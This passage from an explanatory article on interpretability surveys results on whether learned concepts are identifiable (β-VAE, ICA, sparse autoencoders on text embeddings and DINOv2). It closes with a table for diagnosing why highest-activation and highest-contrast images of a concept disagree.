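Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on pictures of simple shapes. When the colours of the floor and background were correlated, a β-VAE scored 0.497 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery. Independent component analysis raised the score to 0.574, and the disjoint method raised it to 0.641. In a separate test with a classifier and no added correlation, independent component analysis scored 0.652 and the disjoint method 0.369. The best method depends on which assumptions hold, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly satisfy the conditions for the disjoint and independent methods.

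Even perfect recovery in this sense does not determine the order, scale or sign of the concepts. The original contrast score depends on the scale and sign of every concept, so a guarantee that the concepts are right is not enough to make the score meaningful.

### What sparse autoencoders add

The strongest case for a single correct set of concepts comes from sparse codes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's internal representation is a sum of features, with at most K active on any input. They also assume that combinations of K features occur in enough variety and that the features' directions are sufficiently distinct. They prove that no other set of features can describe the representations exactly with a lower maximum number of active features per input. A smaller set can describe them exactly only if some input needs at least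 twice as many active features.

They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for "sidewalk-tree" would save effort, but it would be awkward for describing a tree on its own. The same applies to the stroke and bar of a 7. If the dataset also contains 1s, the network has a reason to learn the two parts separately. If the parts always occurred together, no method could separate them.

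To test the theory, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to about 131,000 features. Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoders grew, then came back at larger sizes. An "animal" concept that disappears from one autoencoder may therefore reappear alongside "dog" in a bigger one.

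Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, are more doubtful about the usual training methods. They trained autoencoders on the vision model DINOv2 several times with different random seeds and matched the concepts from each pair of runs. The matched concepts had similar decoder directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.836, where 1 means identical. But of the concepts active on an input in either run, only about 52% were active in both. Two concepts can therefore have similar decoder directions but different example images.

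Nelson and colleagues also prove that repeated training gives nearly the same concepts when the reconstruction is accurate, concepts that occur together have distinct directions, and no two concepts always occur together. Changes to the autoencoder designed to meet these conditions made it almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but improved its stability less consistently on real models.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where almost every input contains a single feature. The two ranking rules select the same images under nearly the same condition, so the guarantee is weaker when the rules disagree.

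These results may not apply to a SENN, which has only a few concepts and often uses all of them at once. They also concern whether the data determine a concept, not whether people can name it. People may be unable to name a concept that recurs in every training run, yet easily name one that appears in only one run, such as a concept that responds to loops.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

The best way to judge a name for a concept in a trained network is by how well it fits the concept's whole pattern of responses. The highest-activation and highest-contrast images are two small samples of that pattern, and their differences can show what to test next. The table lists five common causes of disagreement.

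Checking sign and scale first makes sense because it requires only the saved activations. More than one cause can apply to the same concept. If the cause remains unclear after the tests, a reader can still report both sets of images with their activations and leave the concept unnamed.

| Cause | Sign to look for | Test to run | Claim a reader may then make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or scale artefact | The highest-contrast images barely activate the concept, and another concept is strongly negative or has much larger activations than the rest | Divide each activation by its standard deviation, clip the other concepts' negative values to zero, and rank the images again | If the two sets now agree: "The disagreement came from the encoding and says nothing about the concept's meaning." |
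| Shared part | Both sets contain the same feature, such as a diagonal stroke, but the highest-activation images also activate a second concept | Add the second concept's feature to a high-contrast image, or erase it from a high-activation one, and measure the activation again | If the activation hardly changes: "The concept responds to diagonal strokes." If it changes: "It responds to strokes, and the bar also affects it." |
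| Nested concepts | One concept is active almost whenever the other is, but not the reverse | Measure the broad concept on new images outside the narrow category, such as horses and lizards for "animal" and "dog" | If it responds to them: "This concept covers animals in general, and the other covers only dogs." |
| Duplicate concepts | Two concepts have nearly identical activations on all images, and the highest-contrast images are nearly blank | Average the two concepts, subtract only the remaining ones, and rank the images again | If the new set activates both concepts strongly and alike: "These entries represent the same thing, so their contributions should be added together." |
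| Polysemantic concept | The images fall into unrelated groups, or the subject changes at lower levels of activation | Collect new images of each subject and check that each group activates the concept without the other subject present | If both groups do: "The concept responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars." A single name would be misleading. |
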